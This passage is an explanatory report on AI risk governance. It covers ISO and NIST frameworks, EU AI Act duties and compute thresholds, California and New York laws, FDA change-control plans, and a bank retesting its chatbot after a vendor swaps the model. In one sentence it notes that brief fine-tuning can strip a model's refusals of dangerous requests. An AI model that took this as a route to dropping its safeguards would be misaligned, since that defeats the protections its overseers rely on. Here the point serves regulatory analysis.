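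Suppose the auditor picks the chatbot as a sample. She might ask for the results of the bank's test on 5,000 questions, check that the people who marked the answers were independent, and look for evidence that the bank acted on the Spanish results. If the records are in order, the bank can pass. The auditor doesn't have to rerun the test or decide whether one costly mistake in 1,000 is too many, because the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts and the law.

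The same standard has to work for a bank, a hospital and a company that trains frontier models, so it could hardly set one pass mark for all their systems. Models also change faster than certificates expire. The bank might replace the model behind its chatbot several times during a certificate's three-year term, and the standard's clauses on reassessment are meant to deal with that. A certificate for a particular model would need to specify the version, the tests and the intended use, and someone would have to reissue it after each important change.

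A company that never tests its systems or keeps records would struggle to get through several audits, so a certificate is still some evidence of how a company works. But a certified developer could follow its procedures carefully, document a serious danger and decide to accept it. A customer worried about that danger would learn much more from the test results and the developer's reasons for accepting the danger than from the certificate.

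For similar reasons, a certificate doesn't show that a system complies with the EU's AI Act. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* calls treating it as proof "a category error with liability consequences". The law applies to particular systems and to the companies that supply or use them, whereas the certificate covers an organisation's processes. A system's legal risk category can also differ from its measured risk. The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, and that category applies to a bank's credit-scoring system even if the bank's own measurements show little residual risk. The paper recommends recording both, so that a good test result doesn't lead the bank to ignore its legal duties.

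Much of the paperwork can still be reused. The paper proposes a single register that links each control to the relevant ISO clause, NIST subcategory and article of the AI Act. The bank could then run one bias test and file the report under all three. This should save work, but no field study has tested the scheme yet. The paper also acknowledges that all three documents only partly address general-purpose models and agents. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same controls to general-purpose models as to any other AI.

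### ISO/IEC 23894 and the general risk standard

ISO/IEC 23894 is narrower. It is an AI-specific version of ISO 31000, the general standard behind the cycle of assessment, treatment, monitoring and review. The bank might use ISO 31000 to ask what could go wrong if it opened a branch or changed its cleaning company. For the chatbot, it would have to use the same process to deal with problems such as answers that nobody can explain, or a supplier that changes the model without the bank noticing.

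It is guidance, so an organisation can't be certified for following it. The bank could still use it as the method for the risk assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. NIST's framework could do the same job, and *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* suggests using NIST's four functions as the risk method inside an ISO management system.

| Document | Who is addressed | What to document | Who checks | What follows from failure |
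|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | Organisations of any kind that develop or use AI | Risks, tolerances, tests and decisions | The organisation itself | No direct penalty |
| OECD Principles | Governments and all AI actors | Data, processes and decisions behind a system's output | An OECD committee reviews overall progress; nobody checks each company | No direct penalty |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Developers and deployers of advanced AI | Answers to a public questionnaire | OECD staff, for eligibility and completeness | Possible removal from the public list |
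| OECD due-diligence guidance | Multinational companies across the AI supply chain | Harms, actions taken and their results | The company, or a National Contact Point after a complaint | A possible finding against the company, separate from legal liability |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Policy, risk and impact assessments, controls and audits | Internal auditors and an outside certification body | No certificate, or loss of an existing one |
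| ISO/IEC 23894 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Risk assessments and treatment | The organisation itself | No direct penalty |

### Do organisations use these frameworks, and do they reduce harm?

The evidence on use is thin and partly old. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) cites a McKinsey finding that 17% of companies said in 2022 that they worked to reduce bias and unfairness in AI, up from 13% in 2019. It also cites earlier research on large companies in 2022, which found that 76% had made commitments on AI ethics, hired staff for it or spoken publicly about it, but only 9% documented their data and models and 2% kept a log of incidents.

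Dotan and colleagues cite these percentages without sample sizes or question wording, so it is hard to know how far to trust them. The figures also predate NIST's final framework and ISO/IEC 42001, so they can't show how many companies adopted either. They do suggest that three years after the OECD adopted its principles, far more large companies talked about responsible AI than kept the records it requires. To make this gap easier to measure, Dotan and colleagues turned NIST's framework into a questionnaire of 60 statements about specific actions, which an evaluator can score against evidence.

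The Hiroshima reports are more recent but come from a small group of volunteers. Even among the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the reporting framework, fewer than half filed a report. Bogen and colleagues received 110 responses to a survey that deliberately included people outside the scheme. Researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. About half of respondents knew of the framework, but not in detail. The respondents weren't a random sample of companies, so the survey can't provide an adoption rate.

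These figures measure adoption and awareness, not whether people came to less harm. The closest evidence of an effect comes from some participants in the Hiroshima scheme, who found that writing a report clarified responsibilities and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. That could plausibly prevent accidents, but neither the OECD nor Bogen and colleagues counted accidents before and after.

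A useful study would follow similar companies over several years and compare the harm their systems caused before and after some of them adopted a framework. Simply comparing adopters with everyone else would be misleading, because careful companies are probably more likely to adopt one. Researchers would also need reliable incident logs from both groups, and companies that never adopted a framework have less reason to keep them.

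## What does the law make binding, and where does it use compute thresholds?

Companies can usually ignore NIST's framework, the OECD principles and the ISO standards without breaking the law, but regulators can fine them for violating the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for sensitive uses of AI, such as credit scoring, have no compute threshold. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models usually apply once training compute passes a threshold. California and New York also use a compute threshold, ten times higher than the EU's.

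### High-risk uses: the developer's duties

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, recruitment, border control and the triage of emergency patients. Annex I adds AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The hospital's triage tool is high-risk under Annex III. The bank's chatbot isn't high-risk as long as it only handles questions about fees and lost cards, but customers must still know they are talking to software.

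Suppose the bank also buys a credit-scoring tool. Article 9 requires the vendor, as the tool's developer, to run a risk-management system throughout the tool's life. The vendor must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate how serious they are in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. It must also update this assessment with what it learns from monitoring the tool after sale, and act to address the risks.

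Say the vendor tests the tool on 20,000 old loans. The tool wrongly rejects 3% of good borrowers overall, but 9% of those who moved to the country in the past two years. Under Article 9, the vendor must first try to remove the risk through design, as far as technically feasible. It might stop using the length of time at an address as an input, which brings the 9% down to 5%. The vendor then adds controls for the remaining risk, such as sending recent arrivals' applications to a loan officer. It also has to tell the bank about the weakness and, where appropriate, train the bank's staff. The risk left after these steps must be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the tool as a whole.

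The vendor must choose its metrics and pass marks before testing, so it can't set the limit at 5% after seeing a result of 5%. But the Act doesn't specify the pass marks. Under Article 8, which Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, compliance also takes account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A testing method that is good enough in 2028 may therefore be inadequate a few years later.

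*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022), which analyses the draft law, describes Article 9 as a backup to the articles on data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A developer can meet every requirement in those articles and still have a dangerous system, so Article 9 requires the developer to look for the remaining dangers.

Much of this resembles what NIST recommends, and for most uses in Annex III the vendor checks its own compliance. Biometric systems are the only ones on that list that may need an outside assessor. Unlike NIST's recommendations, the law lets an authority demand the vendor's records, disagree with its judgement and impose a fine.

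### The deployer's duties, and the new dates

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a page from the European Commission's help service for the law, sets out the bank's own duties as a deployer. The bank must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight of the system to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Where the bank controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and representative enough for the purpose. It must also keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months and tell loan applicants that the tool helps decide their case.

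If the bank has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the tool and inform the vendor and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately. Some duties depend on the type of deployer. An employer must tell its workers before it uses a high-risk system on them, and a public authority can't use a system that should be registered in the EU's database but isn't. A bank that follows financial law on internal governance automatically meets the Act's duty to monitor the system.

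None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in Annex I products now start on 2 August 2028.

The main reason was a lack of technical standards. Developers that follow the EU's official standards can presume they comply with the corresponding parts of the law, which is much easier than interpreting words like "acceptable" for themselves. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

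The postponement also lets more systems avoid the rules. If the vendor sells its first copy of the credit-scoring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but the bank's system has none.

### General-purpose models and the 10^25 threshold

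The second track regulates general-purpose models themselves because, unlike a credit-scoring tool, they don't have a purpose that a regulator can put on a list. It has applied since August 2025 and requires developers to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose. A model probably qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. But a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP does.

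Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The basic test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Because this is hard to measure, the law also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*).

The compute threshold is fixed, but the level of capability it is meant to indicate changes. The European Commission says in its guidelines that it expects the bar for "high-impact capabilities" to rise as models improve. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might have been among the world's best in 2023. An identical model released today would be far behind, but the law would still presume that it had high-impact capabilities.

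### Notification and rebuttal

Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once its model passes the threshold, or once it knows that the model will. Developers usually know in advance because they reserve chips months ahead. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run, and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP. A developer whose estimate is lower has to keep counting the compute it uses during training.

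In the notification, the developer gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it was calculated. The developer can also argue that its model is an exception, for example by showing that it does much worse than the leading models on standard tests, or by forecasting this if training hasn't finished. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the stricter duties apply while the Commission decides.

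The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exception, so a developer can't argue that a model able to help with a cyberattack poses no systemic risk on the grounds that it has been trained to refuse. That seems right, since safeguards can fail and need the testing that the stricter duties require. If the Commission grants an exception on other grounds, the developer must notify it again when the facts change substantially, for example because further training has made the model much more capable.

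### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that is under 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It does so with the criteria in Annex XIII, which include:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
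- test results, the model's autonomy, how easily it learns new tasks and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high with at least 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The Commission's power to designate individual models makes the EU's rule more flexible than a compute threshold alone. A small, efficient model that performs as well as the leading models could be subject to the same duties. But the Commission has to notice such a model and decide on it individually, whereas a developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission itself. Six months after designation, a developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

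### What follows from systemic risk

Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks it could create in the EU. The developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack. A voluntary EU Code of Practice explains how to carry out these duties.

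The duties apply throughout the model's life, which the Commission interprets as beginning at the start of the main pretraining run. Anything the developer later does to the model counts as part of the same model. The developer therefore has to start assessing risk before release and continue afterwards. Releasing the model free under an open-source licence doesn't remove these duties, although it exempts less capable models from some of the ordinary duties.

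Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For the year before that, it could not punish anyone for breaking the rules on these models. Models that were already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

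### How to count training compute

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is only as clear as the rules for counting. The Commission's guidelines allow two methods. A developer can count what its chips did:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of each chip × average share of that speed achieved

An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. Running 10,000 of them for 60 days at 40% of that speed would total about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly twice the threshold.

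The other method estimates training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. For many large language models, compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. A rule based on a number needs a cutoff, even though estimates this close to it are not much use for telling a dangerous model from a safe one.

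"Cumulative" means that the developer adds the compute used in later training to the compute used in the first run. If pretraining takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP and reinforcement learning adds 3 × 10^24, the model crosses the threshold during the second stage. Developers count any compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Activity | Does the developer count it? |
|---|---|
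| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of the model itself | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data | Yes, including samples it throws away |
| Training other models whose weights it merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |
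| Training a separate reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |

The last exception matters most for capability. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Suppose a company distils another firm's model, which took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The company uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train its own model and 10^24 to generate private answers from the larger one. Its total is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, even though its model may have learned much of what the larger one can do.

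The practical case for this exception is that the company often can't find out how much compute went into the parent model, and that adding the parent's total to every small model would put many harmless ones over the threshold. But the presumption can then miss a capable distilled model, so the Commission would have to rely on designation to catch it.

The count also leaves out inference compute, so a model's official number stays the same however much its users spend on each task.

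### When does someone who modifies a model become its provider?

Many companies fine-tune models they did not train, and few would do so if they had to take on all the original developer's duties. The Commission therefore treats a company as the provider of a modified model (the Act's word for the developer is "provider") only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

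Suppose the bank gets a copy of a model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. By the formula above, training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model is over the systemic-risk threshold. A third of that training compute is 10^25 FLOP.

The bank fine-tunes the model on 200 million tokens of old customer letters. This takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or one fifty-thousandth of the original training compute. That is far below the threshold, so the bank does not become the model's provider. To cross the threshold, the bank would need to train on more than 3.3 trillion tokens. On H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed, that would take about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

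The answer can change if the bank neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original model took, because the guidelines then replace that figure with the legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the cutoff becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Compute used for the modification | Bank knows the original took 3 × 10^25 | Bank can't know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|
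| 6 × 10^20 FLOP | Not the provider | Not the provider |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Not the provider | Provider |
| 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Provider | Provider |

In the middle row, two banks do exactly the same thing to the same model, and the one with less information has more duties. This is odd, but it gives companies a reason to ask the original developer for the missing number.

If the bank exceeds the threshold, the law presumes that the modified model has systemic risk too. The bank must notify the Commission and carry out the Article 55 duties. Its ordinary paperwork, such as the summary of training data, only has to cover the modification.

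The Commission justifies the test by arguing that such a large modification could create risks the original developer couldn't have foreseen. It admits that few modifications are currently large enough and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

The rule is weak for modifications that use little compute. A short round of fine-tuning can teach a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which could greatly increase systemic risk with far less than a third of the original compute. Because the one-third test is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that whoever did the fine-tuning had become the provider, and a company that checked only its compute use would have no warning of this.

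Staying under the compute threshold also does not exempt the bank from the first track. If the bank turns its fine-tuned model into a credit-scoring system, it becomes the developer of a high-risk system, and Article 9 will apply from December 2027 even though the fine-tuning took only 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

### The United States: from a federal order to state laws

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set the first American compute threshold. Companies had to report to the federal government if they were training a model using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They had to describe how they protected the model and share the results of safety tests, but the order did not require any particular result.

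The order also covered large computing clusters, with a threshold of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. The Secretary of Commerce could replace all these thresholds but never did. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal law has set a similar threshold since.

California uses the same threshold in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training such a model, and has used or intends to use that much compute itself. So a company that lightly fine-tunes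 someone else's frontier model isn't covered.

Every frontier developer must publish basic information when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must follow the framework and review it at least once a year. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments for new frontier models, and regularly tell the state about risks from using models inside the company. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.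 California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Like NIST, California lets a company decide how much risk is acceptable, but the company must disclose that decision and can face legal action for breaking its own published policy.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The act uses the same 10^26 threshold and applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, who will have to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies.

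The EU presumes that the model in the fine-tuning example, at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, has systemic risk, but under the laws of California and New York it isn't a frontier model. Kaplan's figure of less than 10^26 FLOP for most of the Claude models released in 2026 suggests that many of them are also below the American threshold, provided that he and the statutes count compute in the same way. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained one model above the threshold, but the duty to report on each new frontier model would not apply to the models below it.

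Colorado took a different approach, closer to the EU's first track. Its 2024 AI Act covered developers and deployers of systems used in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. Both had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers also needed a risk-management programme and regular impact assessments. The act had no compute threshold. The legislature postponed it until June 2026, and *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* records that Colorado then repealed and replaced it that year. The narrower replacement focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them challenge the results.

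### Who can change the numbers?

Compute thresholds need updating more often than most laws because the compute needed for a given capability changes. How easy they are to update depends on where they are written.

| Threshold | Where it is written | Who can change it, and how | Changed by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, presumed systemic risk (EU) | AI Act, Article 51 | The Commission, by a delegated act that Parliament or the Council can block | No known change |
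| 10^23 FLOP, likely general-purpose model (EU) | Commission guidelines | The Commission, by revising the guidelines | No known change |
| One third of original compute, new provider (EU) | Commission guidelines | The Commission, by revising the guidelines | No known change |
| 10^26 operations, federal reporting (US) | 2023 executive order | The Secretary of Commerce, while the order was in force | Never updated; revoked in January 2025 |
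| 10^26 operations, frontier model (California) | SB 53 | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | No known change |
| 10^26 operations, frontier model (New York) | RAISE Act | The legislature | The 2026 amendments kept the number |

California's Department of Technology must consider each year whether the definitions in SB 53 still fit the technology, and send its recommendations to the legislature. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department can't change the law's compute threshold itself, so the legislature would have to pass a bill before any recommended change took effect.

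The European Commission can amend certain details of the EU AI Act by delegated act, without going through the full legislative process. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds this way when necessary "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art", for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks, which would give the law a more direct measure of capability.

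The Commission has been slow to use this power. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a summary of press reports on an internal note, lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but says it had lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. Dozens of models were likely to pass the 10^25 threshold within months. The threshold was unchanged in the official text of 27 July 2026, and there has been no sign since of a delegated act to replace it.

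Updating the threshold may be difficult partly because different aims require opposite changes. If the threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, it should rise as developers use more compute. But a threshold meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability should fall as algorithms become more efficient. The law defines high-impact capabilities by comparing a model with its rivals, which fits the first aim better.

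Any change would also take time. Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. They can shorten the wait if both say early that they won't object. Otherwise, an act adopted in mid-December 2026 could not take effect before mid-March 2027, and possibly not until June.

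## What must happen when a system changes after it has been assessed?

A vendor can replace the model inside a product overnight, which leaves the organisation with an assessment of a system it no longer uses. Frameworks deal with this through reassessment triggers, which are events or measurements that oblige an organisation to assess a system's risk again. A trigger can be a scheduled date, a defined kind of change, or a result from continuous monitoring.

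Reviews on fixed dates are dependable but slow to catch changes. A bank that reviews its chatbot every January could run an untested model for eleven months if the model changes in February. A rule that requires a review after each significant change works faster, provided somebody knows about the change and agrees that the rule covers it. Monitoring can detect changes that nobody announced, but only if they affect something the organisation measures.

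| Framework | Review at set intervals | Review on a defined change | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | Yes; the organisation chooses how often | No event defined | Yes, including third-party models |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes; the organisation plans the intervals | "Significant" changes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Regular review by the developer | "Substantial modification" | Yes, by developer and deployer |
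| OCC framework for bank examiners | Depends on the use | "Material" changes | Yes, adjusted to the consequences and rate of change |

### Reviews under NIST and ISO

NIST relies mainly on scheduled reviews and monitoring. Govern 1.5 calls for "ongoing monitoring and periodic review of the risk management process and its outcomes", but leaves the frequency to the organisation. A developer could review monthly and a bank every three years, and both would satisfy the text.

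Measure 3.1 calls for people, methods and documents to track "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks", based partly on how the system performs in use. Staff who read a sample of the chatbot's transcripts each week might notice that customers have started asking it for tax advice, a use the bank never mapped. NIST's reason for looking again is that some risks are latent when an organisation first measures them and grow as the system adapts and evolves.

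Under Manage 4.1, the organisation carries out a post-deployment monitoring plan that covers user feedback, incident response, retirement of the system and "change management". Manage 3.2 adds monitoring of pre-trained models, which comes closest to covering a vendor that installs a new model. But none of these subcategories names an event that must trigger a new assessment. The bank could learn of a new model, log it and wait for the next annual review without clearly departing from the text.

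Clause 8.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur. Clause 8.4 has a similar rule for impact assessments. Because the rules cover proposed changes, the organisation should assess a change before making it, although a bank that uses a vendor's system can do this for the vendor's changes only if the vendor announces them in advance.

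The standard doesn't define "significant", so each organisation needs its own definition. One bank might count every new model version, every new source of data and every new action the chatbot can take as significant. Another might count only changes that customers can see, which would exclude a new model behind the same chat window. An auditor could challenge the second definition as too narrow, but the standard has no wording that would settle the matter.

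### Substantial modification in the EU

The AI Act has a more precise rule for high-risk systems. Before selling one, the developer carries out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the purpose for which the developer assessed the system. Article 43(4), as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new conformity assessment after such a modification, even if only the current deployer will use the modified system.

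In the new assessment, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on anything the change doesn't affect. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, cites the EU's general guide on product rules for this.

A deployer that makes a substantial modification becomes the system's provider and takes on the developer's duties. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses the tool to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes probably count as a substantial modification because they alter the tool's purpose and risks.

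Smaller changes are harder to classify. The HR department might use the vendor's settings screen to lower the score that gets an applicant onto the shortlist. No code or training data has changed, but different people now get interviews. The department might also retrain the tool on the latest twelve months of applications and make it slightly worse for one group of applicants. CERRE suggests that regulators publish examples of changes that do and don't require a new assessment, covering changes to the model, its tools and prompts, its safeguards and the people who oversee it. If the bank dismissed half the loan officers who check its credit-scoring tool's rejections, the risk to applicants could rise as much as it would with a worse model.

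The word "foreseen" also gives developers a reason to describe many future updates in the first assessment, since doing so may let them avoid several later ones. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, doubt that developers can foresee changes reliably. They know of no technique for bounding in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they don't expect one soon. A developer that plans to retrain a system therefore can't know how the retrained version will behave until it has tested it.

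Small updates can also add up. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 4% of good candidates, and its developer treats any update that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points as routine. After twelve such updates the figure could reach 6.4%, though no single update counted as a substantial modification. CERRE proposes that the AI Office consider periodic checks on the combined effect, but warns about the extra cost. Comparing each version with the one originally assessed, rather than the previous one, would catch much of this drift with little extra work, since a careful developer tests each version anyway.

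CERRE also urges regulators to keep routine updates outside the rule, because developers might otherwise put off improvements to avoid the paperwork. Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series of papers, and both would benefit from a narrow rule. The concern is still reasonable, since a delayed security fix leaves users exposed.

Monitoring is meant to cover what the rule on modifications does not. Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life to check that the system still complies. Where relevant, the developer must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

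CERRE uses a hospital example to show how updating one system can affect another. One tool scores patients' risk before surgery. A second tool, from another vendor, monitors patients on the ward and uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The first vendor recalibrates its tool on newer records, as planned, and the scores for elderly patients become more accurate. But the ward tool's alarm thresholds were set for the old scores. If a patient who used to score as high-risk now scores as low-risk, the alarm will come later, even though the ward tool itself has not changed. Neither vendor has clearly made a substantial modification. The second vendor could find the problem through monitoring, but only if the hospital shares its data.

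### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed way to handle planned changes. A maker of medical devices normally needs new authorisation before it makes a significant change, which is awkward for software that improves with new data. The maker can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can make the changes in the plan without applying again.

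FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), first finalised in December 2024, is the agency's current guidance for AI. According to the agency's summary in the Federal Register (2024), a plan should contain the planned modifications, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

Suppose the vendor of the hospital's triage tool sells it in the United States as a medical device for adults. In its plan, the vendor commits to retraining the model twice a year on new records, using the same inputs. Before each release, it will test the new version on 10,000 records kept out of training. The current version ranks four gravely ill patients in that set too low. A new version must do no worse than the current one, both overall and in every age group.

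The first retrained version ranks three gravely ill patients too low but misses no more patients in any age group than the version in use, so the vendor can release it and tell hospitals what has changed. The second also misses three, but all are over 80, and the version in use missed only one patient of that age. The second version therefore fails, and the vendor has to keep the version already in use. The vendor can't then relax the rule on age groups, because changing the plan would generally require another submission.

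The vendor can't use the plan to start ranking children or to let the software discharge patients, since both would change what the device is for. The vendor also can't write that it will "install a better model when one becomes available", which is too vague because the FDA expects specific changes that the maker can test. According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), the 2024 guidance widened the title from machine learning to AI in general, but the types of change it considers suitable stayed much the same as in the draft.

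An FDA plan also avoids much of the difficulty that Pacchiardi and colleagues describe. The vendor has to commit to a test and a pass mark before it sees the results, but it doesn't have to predict how a retrained model will behave. This works best for a device with one use and a known way to count its errors. A general-purpose model has so many uses that no vendor could write a test for each.

The AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes, but with less outside scrutiny. Under Article 43(4), when a system keeps learning after sale, changes that its developer determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial. Most developers of Annex III systems check their own compliance, so a plan too vague for the FDA to accept could remain in place until a European authority asked to see it.

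### A bank's vendor replaces the model

Suppose the developer of the bank's chatbot installs a new model, while the chat window, the price and the contract stay the same. The bank last tested the chatbot with the old model, which made four costly mistakes on 4,500 questions in English. Spanish conversations go to bilingual staff.

If the bank is American, its examiners may use the supervisory framework the OCC issued in November 2026. The framework creates no duties for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework still gives a bank a good idea of what an examiner might ask.

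A model's developer knows when it changes, but a bank that uses the model may not. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must keep their documentation up to date for companies that build on them, which isn't the same as warning those companies before an update. CERRE finds that the AI Act largely doesn't specify how companies along the supply chain should tell each other about modifications. NIST's Manage 3.2 leaves monitoring a model to whoever uses it.

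The contract therefore matters most. The bank could ask for 30 days' notice of any change, a version number with every answer and the right to keep the old model for a few months. Without these terms, the bank could ask the chatbot the same 50 questions every night and investigate when many of the answers suddenly change.

**Does the change matter enough for a new assessment?** Under the OCC framework, a bank may reassess a use of AI after a material change. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists factors the bank may consider, including the consequences of a wrong decision, whether anyone can reverse it, and how much the system does without supervision. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff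 draft internal documents. A new model therefore deserves more concern in a chatbot that can freeze cards and move money than in one that only answers questions about fees.

**What must the bank test again?** It can start with the 4,500 English questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose directly measuring how far a model's behaviour has changed by comparing its scores across a range of abilities or its answers to individual questions. Comparing answers suits the bank, which finds that 300 differ in substance from the earlier ones. Staff have already marked answers equivalent to the rest, so they only need to mark these 300.

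The new model corrected three of the four old mistakes but made eight new ones. That makes nine in 4,500, or two per 1,000, twice the bank's limit. At 180,000 conversations a month, costly mistakes would rise from about 160 to 360. Chance could explain the difference between the models, since only eleven results changed between right and wrong. But the bank no longer has a test result that shows the chatbot is under the limit.

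The developer may also be right that the new model is better on average, since six of the eight new mistakes are about joint accounts. If 400 of the test questions are about joint accounts, sending those questions to staff leaves three mistakes in 4,100, or about 0.7 per 1,000. The bank should confirm this on fresh questions, because it chose to exclude joint accounts after seeing the results.

Other tests depend on what the new model could have affected. The bank should check that the chatbot still refuses to give investment advice and still can't be tricked into revealing another customer's balance. It might also repeat the Spanish test, since the new model could be good enough for the bank to lift that restriction. Under the OCC framework, the bank may also reassess privacy when the model, provider, data or purpose changes. The backup menu for days when the chatbot fails doesn't use the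 model, so the bank doesn't need to retest it.

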